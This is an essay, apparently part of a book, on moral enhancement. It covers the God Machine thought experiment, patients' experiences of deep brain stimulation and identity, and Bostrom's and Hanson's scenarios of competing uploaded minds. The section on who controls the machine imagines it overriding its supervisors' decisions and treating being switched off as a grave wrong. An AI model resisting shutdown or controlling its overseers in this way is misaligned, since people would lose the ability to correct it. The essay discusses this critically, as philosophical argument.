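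Persson and Savulescu's example of such an intervention is the God Machine, a computer that monitors every human being's mental states and can alter them within nanoseconds without the person noticing. It intervenes only when someone is about to decide, or has just decided, to commit a grave wrong such as murder, torture or rape. It then makes that person change their mind or forget the idea. It doesn't prevent petty theft, because they think that interfering with freedom is bad in itself and justified only when it prevents something worse. They don't expect anyone to build the machine in the foreseeable future, if ever. They ask whether there is any good reason for the horror that most people feel at the idea.

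### While the machine is idle

Most people never come close to murdering anyone, so the machine would never alter their decisions. Persson and Savulescu argue that these people would remain fully responsible for behaving well. They rely on a 1969 paper by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who argued that people can be responsible for an act even if they could not have done otherwise. In his example, as Diéguez and Véliz tell it, Jones decides to shoot Smith. Black also wants Smith shot, and has secretly arranged to manipulate Jones into doing it if Jones hesitates. Jones doesn't hesitate, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have avoided shooting Smith, yet he seems entirely to blame.

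Persson and Savulescu adapt the case to good behaviour. They imagine a "freaky mechanism" in someone's brain that would force a right decision if the person were about to make a wrong one. The person decides rightly without its help, for the same reasons as anyone else might, and so deserves the same praise. Harris compares this to being in a room without knowing that the door is locked, and says that you would not be free to leave. Persson and Savulescu agree, but reply that you would still be staying freely. If you could try the door but don't bother because you want to stay, you have freely chosen not to find out whether it is locked. It would be strange if your freedom in staying depended on whether it was.

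Harris points out that John Locke, who devised the locked room example, thought the man inside stayed voluntarily but was not at liberty to leave. Harris adds three cases in which a secret block harms someone who never encounters it. In the first, the authorities cancel the passport of someone who is proud of having it but never travels again. In the second, the God Machine replaces a seriously ill patient's hoard of painkillers with sugar pills, and the patient, who was keeping a lethal dose in reserve, dies without needing it. In the third, the machine erases Harris's knowledge of Italian while he sleeps, and he dies before he next tries to speak it.

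All three people have clearly lost something, but they are just as responsible for what they do. If the passport holder spends August at home because she likes her garden, that is still her own choice. A block that people never run into can therefore take away an option without affecting their responsibility for what they choose. How much the loss matters depends on the option. Many people value being able to travel, or to escape unbearable pain, even if they never do either, but it is much harder to see what a kind person loses by being unable to torture a child.

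Pugh finds a more ambitious argument in Harris's writings, that people may be morally responsible only if their choices make a difference to what happens in the world. Under the God Machine, a man's rival will be safe from him whatever the man decides. Pugh connects this with Aristotle's view that people flourish by exercising virtue and not merely by having it. If the machine made it impossible to exercise virtue, it would harm even people who never wanted to do wrong.

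Pugh sees several difficulties with this. The man's control over whether he spares his rival himself or leaves it to the machine may be enough for responsibility. Flourishing also requires such things as friends, and murderers deprive people of those. People would also still have plenty of chances to exercise most virtues, since a man who could not kill his rival could still lie about him, forgive him or lend him money.

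### When the machine intervenes

Frankfurt's argument does not cover people in whom the machine intervenes. Suppose a man decides to strangle his business partner, but the machine changes his mind and he goes home. He deserves no praise for his restraint, because it wasn't his. Similarly, if Jones had hesitated and Black had taken over, Jones would have pulled the trigger but the decision would have been Black's. Persson and Savulescu do not dispute this, since they accept that the machine takes away the freedom and the ability to do grave wrongs.

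The effect on the man depends on how much of his mind the machine alters. *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment* questions whether the idea makes sense, given the usual views of how beliefs and desires lead to intentions. If the man still hates his partner and still believes that killing him would solve everything, his decision to go home doesn't fit with the rest of his mind. He might soon form the same plan again, and the machine would have to stop him every few minutes. If the machine also removes the hatred and the belief, it has started to rewrite his character, which is a much larger change than its inventors describe.

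If the machine changes only the decision, the man is briefly an automaton in the second sense, because he acts on a decision that he did not reach by weighing reasons. He still directs the rest of his evening, so he loses far less agency than critics of moral enhancement fear, although someone whom the machine stopped every few minutes would find it hard to direct anything. The man would also misunderstand himself, because he doesn't notice the change and would probably say that he had thought better of it.

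The same paper argues that nobody living under the machine could justifiably praise themselves or others for not committing a grave wrong. A woman who nearly killed her husband and then stopped could never know whether she had stopped herself. This is a real loss of knowledge, but she still deserves the credit if the machine was idle at the time, even though nobody can be sure that it was. People already have a similar doubt about whether they would have committed crimes if they had not feared prison.

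It would also matter whether people knew about the machine. The person in the locked room deliberates normally only because they don't know that they can't leave. As Pugh notes, Aristotle held that people make choices about what they believe is in their power. Someone who knew that murder was impossible could no longer seriously decide against it. They might also try less hard to control their temper, since the machine would stop the worst acts, and then behave badly in smaller ways that it doesn't prevent.

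Harris objects that the machine would stop people from learning from their moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu reply that people could still learn from wrongs such as tax evasion, and that some lessons involve too much harm to be worth learning. They quote Ivan in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, who describes how two parents abused their little daughter and asks why anyone should have to know good and evil if it requires such suffering. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* (2014), a review of the debate, cites the philosopher David DeGrazia's similar view that moral behaviour is extremely important regardless of how free it is. On this view, which is the best argument for the machine, the would-be strangler does lose some freedom, but his partner's life is worth more.

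### Who controls the machine

Sparrow objects that Persson and Savulescu neglect the political side of freedom. He borrows the philosopher Philip Pettit's example of a kind master who could thwart everything his slave does but never interferes. The slave is still not free, because he lives at the master's mercy. The God Machine could likewise control any motive it chose, so Sparrow concludes that it dominates even the people it leaves alone and removes their freedom altogether.

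"Altogether" seems too strong, since governments also have the power to lock up innocent people, and citizens can still be free if they have enough control over how officials use it. Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review the machine's list of forbidden acts, but they would have the machine intervene if members were about to legalise the torture of innocent people. It would then have power over the minds of its own supervisors. That might be harmless as long as its judgement was sound. But Harris imagines that it might conclude that sight and sexual pleasure lead people into temptation, and arrange for all future children to be born without either. If it also came to count switching it off as a grave wrong, nobody could decide to do so.

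Critics who appeal to freedom also have to explain how valuable it is, and Pugh thinks this leads them into a dilemma. The freedom must be valuable enough to outweigh the harm to victims, but not so valuable that measures most people accept would be terrible violations of it. For example, a naval correctional unit painted its holding cells Baker-Miller pink after studies suggested that the colour reduced aggression, and violent confrontations decreased. The paint gave the prisoners no reasons to behave better. If changing people's feelings without giving them reasons undermines morality itself, then the paint undermined it too, which is hard to believe.

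Pugh's argument relies on the parity principle, which compares interventions by their costs and benefits, regardless of whether they act on the brain directly or through the surroundings. He allows that critics may find a relevant difference between the two kinds. One suggestion is that people have more control over influences they can perceive, as when a prisoner can see that the walls are pink.

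### Being the author of one's own life

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argues that genetic enhancement differs from upbringing in the relationship between the people involved. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), he worried that people whose genes others had designed might be unable to see themselves as the sole authors of their own lives. Parents who teach a child to be honest must in principle be able to justify honesty with reasons the child could accept. The child can argue back and may change the parents' minds, which is impossible for an embryo.

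Sparrow applies this to moral enhancement. A lesson and a drug might have the same effect on someone's brain, but a teacher treats the pupil as an equal who can answer, while someone who imposes a drug treats the recipient as an object to adjust. He concedes that Habermas may exaggerate how much of moral education is conversation, since some of it is conditioning. A toddler who stops hitting her brother because she hates sitting on the stairs has not been persuaded. But her parents can still explain their reasons when she is older, and she can tell them they were wrong.

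Habermas's worry is much weaker when people change themselves. If the woman who gives too little to the poor takes a sympathy drug because she is ashamed of herself, she is carrying out her own decision. If her government puts the same drug in the water supply, she may feel the same sympathy and give the same amount, but she is carrying out the government's plan for her. Sparrow accepts that voluntary change can respect autonomy and even increase it. His strongest criticism is that an earlier self may tyrannise a later one, as when Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens.

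Pugh discusses an example from Douglas which suggests that consent matters more than the method. A man thinks he should care more about the global poor, so he sets his television to show images of poverty too briefly for him to notice consciously. Harris finds this acceptable because the man chose it for reasons that remain available to him. Pugh replies that someone could choose a drug for the same reasons, and that this justification would not apply if somebody else had secretly set up the television.

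Even the God Machine would be less disturbing if a man who was afraid of his own temper had asked for it. When it stopped him from strangling his partner, it would be doing what he had wanted when he was calm. But he would need to be able to withdraw his request, or his earlier self would have become the kind of master that Pettit describes. He would also have to make the request freely, which is doubtful if a parole board will release him only if he agrees. And an intervention that someone freely chose may still not feel like their own doing afterwards. Some patients who agreed to electrical brain stimulation later reported losing control of themselves.

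## Patients whose brains are electrically stimulated

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons place electrodes in the brain and connect them under the skin to a generator below the collarbone, which sends electrical pulses to one small region, much as a pacemaker does to the heart. Patients have the treatment to move more easily or to relieve a mental illness, but the current can also change their moods, desires and habits, sometimes within minutes. This self-modification is modest compared with Gandhi's pill, but people have actually chosen it, and researchers can ask them what it was like.

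### What the implants can do

In *Deep Brain Stimulation*, Sremic, Krsek and Baticic (October 2025) reviewed the treatment's uses and psychological effects. The US Food and Drug Administration first approved it in 1997 for essential tremor, a disorder that makes people shake. The agency added Parkinson's disease in 2002 and, under a special exemption, the movement disorder dystonia in 2003. Obsessive-compulsive disorder is the only psychiatric condition for which the agency has approved it, also under an exemption. Doctors are still testing it for depression, anorexia, addiction and Tourette syndrome, and the results for depression are mixed.

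None of this resembles the larger working memory that the buyer of 2025 pays for. Some studies of patients with depression have found slight improvements in memory and attention, but Sremic and colleagues think these often come from the relief of symptoms rather than directly from the current. Patients with Parkinson's disease more often lose a little ability, most commonly some fluency in finding words. Engineers are developing adaptive systems that respond to the brain's activity instead of stimulating it continuously. For psychiatric use, they first need to find signals that reliably track mood.

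Doctors can change the voltage or switch the current off. That makes stimulation safer to try than older operations such as the leucotomy, in which surgeons permanently damaged part of the brain. However, inserting the electrodes can cause bleeding, infection or small lesions, which switching off the current does not undo.

### A repaired body and a stranger's mind

Much of the philosophical debate began with a study of 29 people who had Parkinson's disease. In *Neurosurgery in Parkinson disease*, Schüpbach, Gargiulo and colleagues (2006) assessed them before surgery and again 18 to 24 months after stimulation began. The patients moved much better, coped better with daily life and showed no significant change in cognition, but their social adjustment did not improve. Marital conflicts occurred in 17 of 24 couples, and only 9 of the 16 patients who had been working before the operation returned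 to work.

De Haan, Rietveld and colleagues (2017) report in *Becoming more oneself?* that 19 of these 29 patients said in the interviews that they felt strange or unfamiliar to themselves after surgery. One said, "I don't feel like myself anymore". Six reflected on how the device related to their body, and only three found it hard to accept. One of those three made an artwork from her chest X-ray, and the difficulty went away.

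An implant does not necessarily make people feel like robots. Chacón Gámez, Brugger and Biller-Andorno (2021) note in *Parkinson's Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life* that some patients in earlier research had felt like a machine or a cyborg, but their own interviews with 19 Swiss patients and 17 family caregivers found no such trouble with the device. In another study, which de Haan and colleagues cite, 42 patients with Parkinson's disease said the device was "not a big issue", and most seldom thought about it.

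Some patients dislike having the implant. In *Lived experiences, depression, and quality of life in Korean women*, one patient with Parkinson's disease felt hurt whenever she touched the battery in the shower, and another stopped wearing sleeveless tops because the battery and the scar showed. They were unhappy about how their bodies looked and felt, which is different from fearing that a machine was directing their thoughts.

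The 19 patients who felt unfamiliar to themselves are more relevant to radical enhancement, but it is hard to say what caused the feeling. Schüpbach and colleagues followed only people who had the operation, so they had no comparison group of similar patients who had not. Some of the 19 were apathetic. Many patients had also grown so used to their disability that at first they did not dare trust their recovered bodies. Parkinson's disease keeps progressing after surgery, and doctors usually reduce the patient's medication. According to Chacón Gámez and colleagues, the disease and the drugs also greatly affect personality and behaviour.

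Asking patients whether they have changed may not be enough either. De Haan and colleagues describe a study by Pham and colleagues of 40 patients with Parkinson's disease. Three months after surgery, relatives said the patients gave less thought to consequences, but the patients rated themselves as unchanged in this respect. Lewis and colleagues interviewed 27 patients, 6 of whom thought their personality had changed, while 10 caregivers thought the patient's personality had changed. The caregivers could have been mistaken, or worn out by years of nursing. But if stimulation makes people less reflective, it may also make them less likely to notice the change.

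### Becoming more oneself

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder suffer from intrusive thoughts, or feel driven to repeat acts such as washing and checking, sometimes for nearly all their waking hours. De Haan and colleagues interviewed 18 of them, aged 26 to 65, between 6 and 91 months after surgery to implant a brain stimulator. Thirteen said they had become more themselves, four said they had not changed, and one felt less herself. Nobody felt alienated by the device. One patient had come to treat it as part of her, the way people forget about an artificial hip.

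Some patients said they had changed completely and others said they had not changed at all, but sometimes they meant the same thing. They acted and spoke more freely but kept their convictions. A man the researchers call Peter had spent decades counting things and avoiding germs, and even performed rituals in his dreams. He insisted that he was the same person, but he had to get used to hearing himself accept invitations.

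Some changes could still feel foreign. The woman who felt less herself had wanted sex constantly after the operation, and said it was as if someone else were standing next to her having these desires. Her therapist found a better setting, and the feeling stopped. She also had a shorter temper than before, and another therapist, who had known her since she was 15, agreed that this had not really belonged to her.

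A patient who acts on the effects of an electrode may still direct their own life, and so not be an automaton in the second sense. An earlier paper, *The phenomenology of deep brain stimulation-induced changes in OCD*, quotes a patient who was scared to find herself doing things without thinking. She had lashed out at her children, and said that this did not fit her. Peter also acted without thinking when he said yes to a birthday party, but he did so because he wanted to go. For years his compulsions had kept him from doing what he wanted. Although he now deliberated less, his agency had probably grown, because he could stand by his reason for accepting once he thought about it.

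De Haan and colleagues suggest why their patients were happier with the changes than the Parkinson's patients of 2006. Both groups became more direct, more irritable and readier to give their opinions. An anxious person may find this a release, but someone who only wanted to stop shaking may not welcome it. The two groups were also stimulated in different, though closely connected, parts of the brain.

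The figure of 13 out of 18 is not a reliable estimate of how often patients feel more themselves. The researchers deliberately chose people with varied experiences, and therapists sometimes recommended patients who were good at describing theirs. The patients had also received cognitive behavioural therapy, and one said a separate therapy for his past had helped him recover the boy he used to be.

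Depression makes an interesting comparison because it changes how people see themselves. For *Personal and relational changes following deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression*, Thomson, Segrave and colleagues (2023) interviewed six patients and five caregivers shortly before surgery, then spoke to all but one of the patients again 9 to 11 months after stimulation began. This let them compare what people had expected with what they then experienced.

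One man, referred to as Christopher, had worried that he might end up "like Jekyll and Hyde", with different values. Afterwards he said he was the man he had been twenty years earlier. The relative who cared for him broadly agreed, but found him a little more self-centred than before. Christopher had also felt like a "monstrosity" for a while with the hardware in his body, but got over it. Another patient noticed only "little sparks" of her old self. A third patient, according to her caregiver, sometimes felt unlike herself and had had manic episodes while experimenting with the stimulation.

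Long illness can make it hard to know what a patient was like before it. One caregiver said they had forgotten what the real patient was like, and did not blame the implant. Adrian, a patient in the study of obsessive-compulsive disorder, had been ill since he was 13. After decades of compulsions, he had no healthy adult self to return to, so he looked for signs that he was becoming like his father.

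### How much the interviews can show

A large debate depends on these small studies. In *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, Shaw, Pyreddy and colleagues (2025) reviewed 77 publications from 2014 to 2024 on the ethics of such treatments. Sixty-five were literature reviews, commentaries or other opinion pieces, ten were interview studies, and only two were original articles with quantitative data.

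These figures show how few new observations the ethical debate has had to draw on. They do not mean that hardly anyone has measured what stimulation does to mood or memory, since a search for ethics papers will find a lot of opinion. Shaw and colleagues also report the criticism that influential papers keep citing the same few studies and wrongly describe the difficulty of returning to ordinary life as a change in personality.

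Even an improvement in symptoms may not come from the current. In a depression trial that de Haan and colleagues describe, 3 of 15 patients responded to real stimulation over 16 weeks and 2 of 14 to a sham version. Another trial did find a significant difference between real and sham stimulation. If hope and close medical attention can relieve depression, they might also make someone feel bolder or more like their old self. Switching the device on and off without telling the patient is a better test of the current's effect than an interview alone, but it can't detect slower effects, such as those of going back to work after twenty years.

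### Estrangement and approval

The ethicist Frederic Gilbert and colleagues call some of these experiences self-estrangement. *Narrative Devices* summarises this as an abrupt, involuntary change in how someone experiences themselves that leaves them unable to identify with who they were. *Clarifying the Normative Significance of 'Personality Changes' Following Deep Brain Stimulation* (Pugh, 2020) describes two forms. In deteriorative estrangement, patients feel that their self has got worse and that they are powerless over it. In restorative estrangement, they feel that they have regained something central to who they were before the illness.

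Gilbert's interviews with people who tried a different implant, a brain-computer interface that forecast epileptic seizures, include a case of the second kind. In *Embodiment and Estrangement*, a woman says that the device seemed alien at first but that eventually "it became me". It gave her confidence, and she felt she could do anything. *Narrative Devices* points out that Gilbert and colleagues do not treat restorative estrangement as purely beneficial, because it can involve distorted perceptions and alienation from one's previous self. Feeling able to do anything may be a sign of recovered confidence or of a lost sense of danger.

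A patient's liking a change is a good reason to leave the settings alone, but it does not settle whether the change matters morally, partly because liking a change is different from recognising it as one's own. Janet, another patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder, became more outspoken and less interested in other people after her treatment. She lost friends and did not much like the new behaviour, but she thought it was closer to who she really was, because her illness had made her adapt too much to everyone else. If her doctors had asked only whether she was pleased, they might have tried to remove something she considered her own.

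The change can also affect other people. Adrian lost about 95 per cent of his compulsions and was delighted. He talked to strangers, enjoyed dinners with friends and started listening to Johnny Cash instead of the Rolling Stones. His wife was glad that he suffered less, but said he was not the man she had married. He missed signs that people were annoyed with him, and he told their friends all about brain stimulation without asking much about their lives. Doctors tried other settings, but the compulsions came back at once, so the couple had to choose between a treatment that strained their marriage and an illness that had dominated his life.

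The most serious problem arises if the stimulation changes the judgement the patient uses to approve of it. Pugh contrasts this with a change in behaviour alone, citing an elderly man who developed aggressive sexual urges during stimulation. Once the urges were satisfied, the man said he could not control them and did not want them. Because he still had his own values, he could recognise that something was wrong and ask for help, whereas a patient whose values had shifted might see nothing to complain about.

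So far, there is little sign that stimulation often changes patients' values. De Haan and colleagues found that their patients' convictions and moral outlook stayed much the same. Shaw and colleagues mention one possible exception, a woman with severe Tourette syndrome who was happy to feel more normal after stimulation, but whose family worried about changes in her political and religious views. We can't tell from a single case whether the current altered her values or she changed her mind as people do when they recover from a long illness.

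Unlike Gandhi's pill, stimulation can be switched off, which may restore the patient's earlier judgment. In a case Pugh discusses, a man with Parkinson's disease could move well with the stimulation on, but became severely manic and could no longer make sound decisions. With it off, he thought clearly but could hardly move. While it was off, doctors asked him whether to continue the treatment, and he chose to, knowing that he would have to live on a psychiatric ward.

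His choice is easier to respect because he made it while clear-headed, after considering both lives. The case would have been much harder if he had refused stimulation while it was off and begged for it whenever it was on. Pugh doubts that current ideas of autonomy in medicine always give doctors enough guidance in such conflicts. The unstimulated patient isn't always the better judge, because someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder may decide under the influence of the compulsions that the treatment relieves.

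In *Losing Meaning* (2021), the philosopher Muriel Leuenberger describes a further loss that a patient's approval might hide. She points out that people can explain an outburst by what provoked it or by their not having eaten. The second explanation can be a relief, but it makes the anger something that happened to them rather than a meaningful response. She argues that an electrode encourages such explanations because it works fast and its causal role is obvious. Her example, from an older debate, is Sam, who lost his rough edges and his interest in pornography when he took the antidepressant Prozac. He had defended these traits for years, and now they seemed to have been an illness.

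Sam did not have to draw that conclusion, because a feeling can have a chemical cause and still be a sensible response to something. But Leuenberger's point is about how people come to see themselves, and the danger would be greater for someone with many adjustable feelings. A wife who could look up the setting that made her fond of her husband might start to wonder whether her fondness had anything to do with him. Slower methods that require the person's own effort, such as psychotherapy or Callard's music class, give people more reasons they can cite for their feelings.

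### The moral self

Adrian's wife was most troubled by how he treated other people. She did not complain that he had forgotten their wedding or changed his taste in music. Research on what makes someone seem like the same person suggests that her reaction is typical. In five experiments, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) found that people considered moral traits more essential to identity than any other part of the mind, including memory, which many philosophers have tied to identity.

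In *Neurodegeneration and Identity* (2015), the psychologist Nina Strohminger and the philosopher Shaun Nichols moved from imagined cases to real ones, studying people whose relatives had one of three diseases. Alzheimer's disease and frontotemporal dementia affect the mind, and the second often damages moral behaviour. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis mainly takes away control of movement. The Association for Psychological Science's *How Others See Our Identity Depends on Moral Traits, Not Memory* reports that 248 relatives, mostly spouses or partners, rated how much the patient had changed on 30 traits and whether the patient still seemed the same person underneath.

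Frontotemporal dementia disrupted patients' perceived identity most, and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis least. Changes in moral traits strongly predicted whether relatives saw the patient as a different person. Memory loss, depression and nonmoral changes in personality had almost no measurable effect, though loss of language had some. Relationships also deteriorated more when the patient seemed like a different person. These findings rely on relatives' impressions, and a husband who has quarrelled with his wife for years may remember her earlier character as better than it was.

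Starmans and Bloom (2018), in *Nothing Personal*, object that experiments of this kind confuse similarity with personal identity. As Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu (2020) explain the objection in *The moral self and moral duties*, a man who loses his conscience in an accident may be very unlike his old self, but he still owes the same debts and does not need a new passport. When people call him a different person, they may only mean that he has changed a lot. Lithuanian has separate phrases for being the same individual and being the same in kind. When researchers used the first phrase, people were more willing to say that someone who had lost his memories was still the same person.

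Everett and colleagues tried to answer the objection by asking about duties. People have special duties to their mother because of who she is, and those duties do not disappear when she changes her job or hair colour. So if losing her conscience weakened them, that might show that people were thinking about identity and not just similarity. In the first study, 290 people imagined that a mad scientist had swapped the brains of a stranger and someone close to them. In one version nothing else changed, in another both patients lost all their memories, and in a third both lost their moral conscience.

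When nothing else changed, 18 per cent of participants said that neither patient was their loved one. After memory loss, 32 per cent said so, and after the loss of conscience, 40 per cent did. Participants then learned that there was only enough medicine to save one patient. The share who would have saved neither was 7 per cent when nothing else had changed, 5 per cent after memory loss and 23 per cent after the loss of conscience.

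The second study asked 288 people which patient they would take home and care for. This time, losing their conscience did not make a loved one's identity seem less secure than losing their memories or having no mental change. People felt less duty to care for someone who had lost either their memories or their conscience, and the reduction was about the same for both. Everett and colleagues could not explain why the earlier result did not recur.

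Even the first result does not settle the dispute. The patients without a conscience no longer cared about their families and felt nothing when the scientist threatened to torture them. Someone might refuse to save such a patient because they thought the patient was dangerous, even if they were sure it was the same person. Everett and colleagues also argue that similarity and identity may not be fully separable, since Parfit's theory counts lasting traits among the connections that matter. This reply is reasonable for anyone who shares Parfit's view, but it won't persuade someone who thinks a person can survive any change of character.

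How much a person seems to have changed also depends on whether the moral change is for better or worse. In *Addiction, Identity, Morality* (2019), Earp, Skorburg and colleagues report six studies with 3,620 people. In the first, participants rated how different a man named Jim had become, on a scale where 100 meant a completely different person. The average rating was 74 when Jim became addicted to drugs and 65 when he recovered. Later studies confirmed that moral decline made people seem more changed than moral improvement did. One explanation is that people believe everyone has a good true self, so they see improvement as revealing that self and decline as losing it.

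This is a reason for caution about the patients who felt more themselves, because some of them may have been saying, in part, that they approved of the change. One woman judged whether new behaviour belonged to her by how pleased she was with it. But Janet disliked some of her new traits and still thought they were hers, so approval cannot be the whole explanation. Most patients who wondered about this compared themselves with how they had been before the illness.

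### From treatment to enhancement

Someone who became far more intelligent than anyone has ever been could not make that comparison. Christopher could recognise the man he had been twenty years earlier, and Peter could see that he was doing what he had long wanted to do. The Austen reader would have no earlier period of superhuman intelligence to remember, and no father who had shown the same traits. She might still say that the treatment had revealed her true self, but if people tend to describe any improvement that way, this would be weak evidence that she had kept what she cared about.

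The patients' changes were also small compared with radical enhancement. Most patients kept their convictions, and their abilities stayed within the human range, so their experience cannot show whether a mind would keep its values if its powers grew a thousandfold. None of them became an automaton in the first sense, since they described their feelings in detail, but no one had replaced the parts of their brains that produce feeling.

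People trying an enhancement would be safer if they could switch the device off, since they could spend a month with it on and a month with it off before deciding. This would protect them only against effects that stop when the current does. Janet's friends would not necessarily come back if her doctors turned off the stimulator. The safeguard would also disappear once a device had replaced part of the brain, as it does for the buyer of 2025, who has no biological brain left by 2250.

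The clinical evidence is more useful for showing how people notice that they have changed. The drivers in New Zealand realised on their own that they were driving without thinking. Many of the patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder did not notice that their compulsions took up less time until a therapist or relative pointed it out, perhaps because the new behaviour felt so natural. Adrian had been transformed for several minutes before someone asked whether he had noticed.

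Someone planning a larger change could therefore ask people who know them well to watch for particular effects. These observers would need to have different interests in the result, because some might prefer the person as they were. Janet's old friends were used to her putting their friendship ahead of her own feelings, and they might have advised her to go back to doing so.

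## Uploaded minds that compete and outsource their thinking

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, describes how minds could lose conscious experience, or everything they enjoy, without anyone wanting it. In his scenario, people upload themselves and make copies, the copies compete for work, and the most productive kinds of mind multiply fastest. Bostrom uses the scenario to argue against the view that evolution will go on producing things worth having because it has produced consciousness and culture so far. He does not predict that the scenario will happen.

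### Two ways for it to go wrong

Bostrom calls his first scenario "The Mindless Outsourcers". Neuroscientists learn to separate uploaded minds into modules, such as one for arithmetic and one for language, and to connect modules from different minds. Suppose the Austen reader has uploaded her mind and earns her living as an editor. For small fees, modules take over her accounts and letters, much as her yearly upgrades did. Eventually she pays for an executive module, which examines her goals and makes her personal decisions for her. If she refused these services, she would be slower than rivals who bought them.

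Once she has the executive module, she is close to being an automaton in the second sense, because she no longer weighs reasons for most of what she does. If the modules do nearly all the work and feel nothing, there may soon be little left of her that feels anything. Bostrom imagines a society like this, with structures more intricate and intelligent than anything that exists today but nobody whose welfare matters. He compares these structures to multinational companies, which are complex but have no feelings beyond those of the people in them. He doesn't mind if machines replace biological humans, as long as the machines are conscious.

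In his second scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers are conscious but do nothing except drab, repetitive work, perhaps to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". They have no jokes, love affairs, sport or philosophy, because none of these is profitable. Such workers need not be automatons in either sense, since they might work for reasons they had considered and accepted, but they would have lost most of the things people now want for their own sake.

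### From copying to poverty

The process starts with fast copying. A human couple can have about one child a year, and the child takes well over a decade to grow up. An upload could copy itself almost instantly, and the copy would be an adult with all the original's skills. Bostrom thinks a population of uploads might double in days or less.

Incomes would then fall. Average income rises only when the economy grows faster than the population, as it has for about two centuries. Bostrom attributes this partly to slow human reproduction and partly to evolution, which gave people a desire for sex and children but no great desire to have as many descendants as possible. Some groups come closer to the maximum, such as the Hutterites, a religious community that rejects birth control and averages nine children per woman. Uploads with a similar attitude to copying could soon outnumber everyone else,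 and a government that guaranteed each copy a minimum income would go bankrupt.

The economist Robin Hanson, the leading forecaster of such a world, told Gizmodo that wages would fall to the cost of running the hardware, plus each copy's share of the cost of training, plus whatever it took to get two good workers to compete for the job. If training an editor cost $1 million and her employer made a million copies, training would add only a dollar to each copy's wage.

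Meanwhile, modules that followed a common standard could work with more partners and earn more, so other modules would adopt the standard, and outsourcing would become cheaper. Uploads living close to subsistence would need the savings. If the editor spent an hour a day reading *Emma*, she could pay for fewer copies of herself than a rival who spent that hour working. Minds without her love of novels would become more common, even if nobody removed it from hers.

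*Technology will destroy human nature* compares this process to Spiegelman's monster, a strand of viral RNA that biologists copied repeatedly in a test tube. The RNA no longer had to infect anything, and shorter strands copied faster, so it lost most of its genes. The spread of farming is a closer parallel. Assadi explains in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported more people on the same land, so farmers usually won when the two groups fought over it. Hardly anyone would have chosen that outcome. Bostrom's uploads could likewise lose consciousness without any mind deciding to give it up, whereas Schneider's superintelligence might drop it to make itself more efficient.

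### Whether play and art could survive as signals

People danced and told jokes long before they were rich, so these habits are not just a luxury of modern life. One explanation is that they are hard-to-fake signals of health, intelligence or status, like a peacock's tail, which only a fit bird can grow. If uploads also needed to impress one another, art might still help them compete.

Bostrom is sceptical. Many natural displays serve to attract mates, which uploads wouldn't need to do because they would reproduce by copying. Uploads could also prove their qualities without extravagant displays. Lenders already look at a borrower's bank statements rather than his watch, and an employer could pay an auditor to inspect an upload's mind directly. Even if extravagant displays survived, they might not be worth having. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest, for example, competed in potlatch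 ceremonies by publicly destroying great quantities of wealth.

The auditing argument is most persuasive when applied to abilities such as arithmetic. It is weaker for friendship and teamwork, because two uploads deciding whether to work together for a century might learn more from an evening of conversation than from an auditor's report. But an upload could presumably hire a module to supply the conversation, and then its jokes would still serve as signals, though perhaps nobody would find them funny.

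### What it means to be outcompeted

Suppose, for illustration, that outsourcers grow by 10 per cent in each period. Hobbyists earn as much but spend a tenth of their gains on leisure, so they grow by 9 per cent. If outsourcers start as 1 per cent of the total, then after *n* periods

*outsourcers ÷ hobbyists = (1/99) × (1.10/1.09)ⁿ*

After 250 periods, outsourcers are only about 9 per cent of the total. They reach half after about 503 periods and 99 per cent after about 1,006. Reaching 99 per cent would take less than twelve years if the economy doubled every month, but about 2,100 years if it doubled every fifteen years, roughly as today's does. The number of hobbyists keeps growing throughout, and none of them has to give up a hobby.

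Bostrom would say that the hobbyists had been outcompeted because their share had shrunk. He distinguishes this from the usual evolutionary sense, in which one group takes the other's resources until the other dies out. He thinks even a shrinking share would be a disaster, because outsourcers would use up space, sunlight and matter that hobbyists could have put to better use. That is a reason to regret that so little of the universe would contain anything worthwhile. But the hobbyists would live as well as ever, and nobody would have become an automaton.

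But growth like this could not last for 1,006 periods, because the number of hobbyists alone would grow by a factor of more than 10³⁷. Bostrom points out that even a civilisation spreading in every direction at the speed of light would gain resources far more slowly than an exponentially growing population would need them. Once there is no more room, a small disadvantage in growth, harmless until then, becomes fatal. Suppose there is room for only a billion minds, and both groups shrink in proportion at the end of each period to fit. Their shares change as before, but the number of hobbyists falls from 990 million to 10 million over the 1,006 periods, and after about 2,800 periods fewer than one is left.

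### Hanson's contented workers

Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, accepts most of this economics but thinks the result would be a good place to live. He calls uploads "ems", short for brain emulations. He expects nearly all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of hardware costs once employers can choose among copies of a thousand people. Copies of the thousand most productive people, who would be about as exceptional as today's Olympic champions, would earn most of the money and work perhaps twelve hours a day.

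But their poverty would not bring hunger, sickness or pain, and they would spend their free time in beautiful virtual surroundings. Hanson expects many of them to be married and religious, because productive people tend to be, and he thinks productive people are happier. Most ems would be temporary copies that ended after a short task. He says they would think of this as forgetting part of the day rather than as dying. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* explains the attraction for employers, who could save a worker's mind when it was fresh and start a new copy from that state for each job. No copy would work long enough to become tired or bored.

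Bostrom (2017), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an extract from his book *Superintelligence*, warns readers not to judge such lives by how they would feel about never seeing their own families again. The warning is fair because employers would copy people who liked working. But the workers' approval of their lives would not give people today a reason to want that future, just as the approval of Agar's pod people would not. Hanson asks only that readers try to see the world as ems would before rejecting it, and he admits that some may still reject it to stay true to their own values.

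Scott Alexander thinks Hanson underestimates how much employers would change their workers' minds. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), he points out that a company could give ems the equivalent of a stimulant drug, with none of its effects on the body, until their attention never wandered from the task. It could also control their reward centres, the parts of the brain that make an activity feel worth doing, so that they never wanted to think about anything else. Alexander sees almost no interesting difference between an economy of such workers and one of machines that mine metal to build more mining machines.

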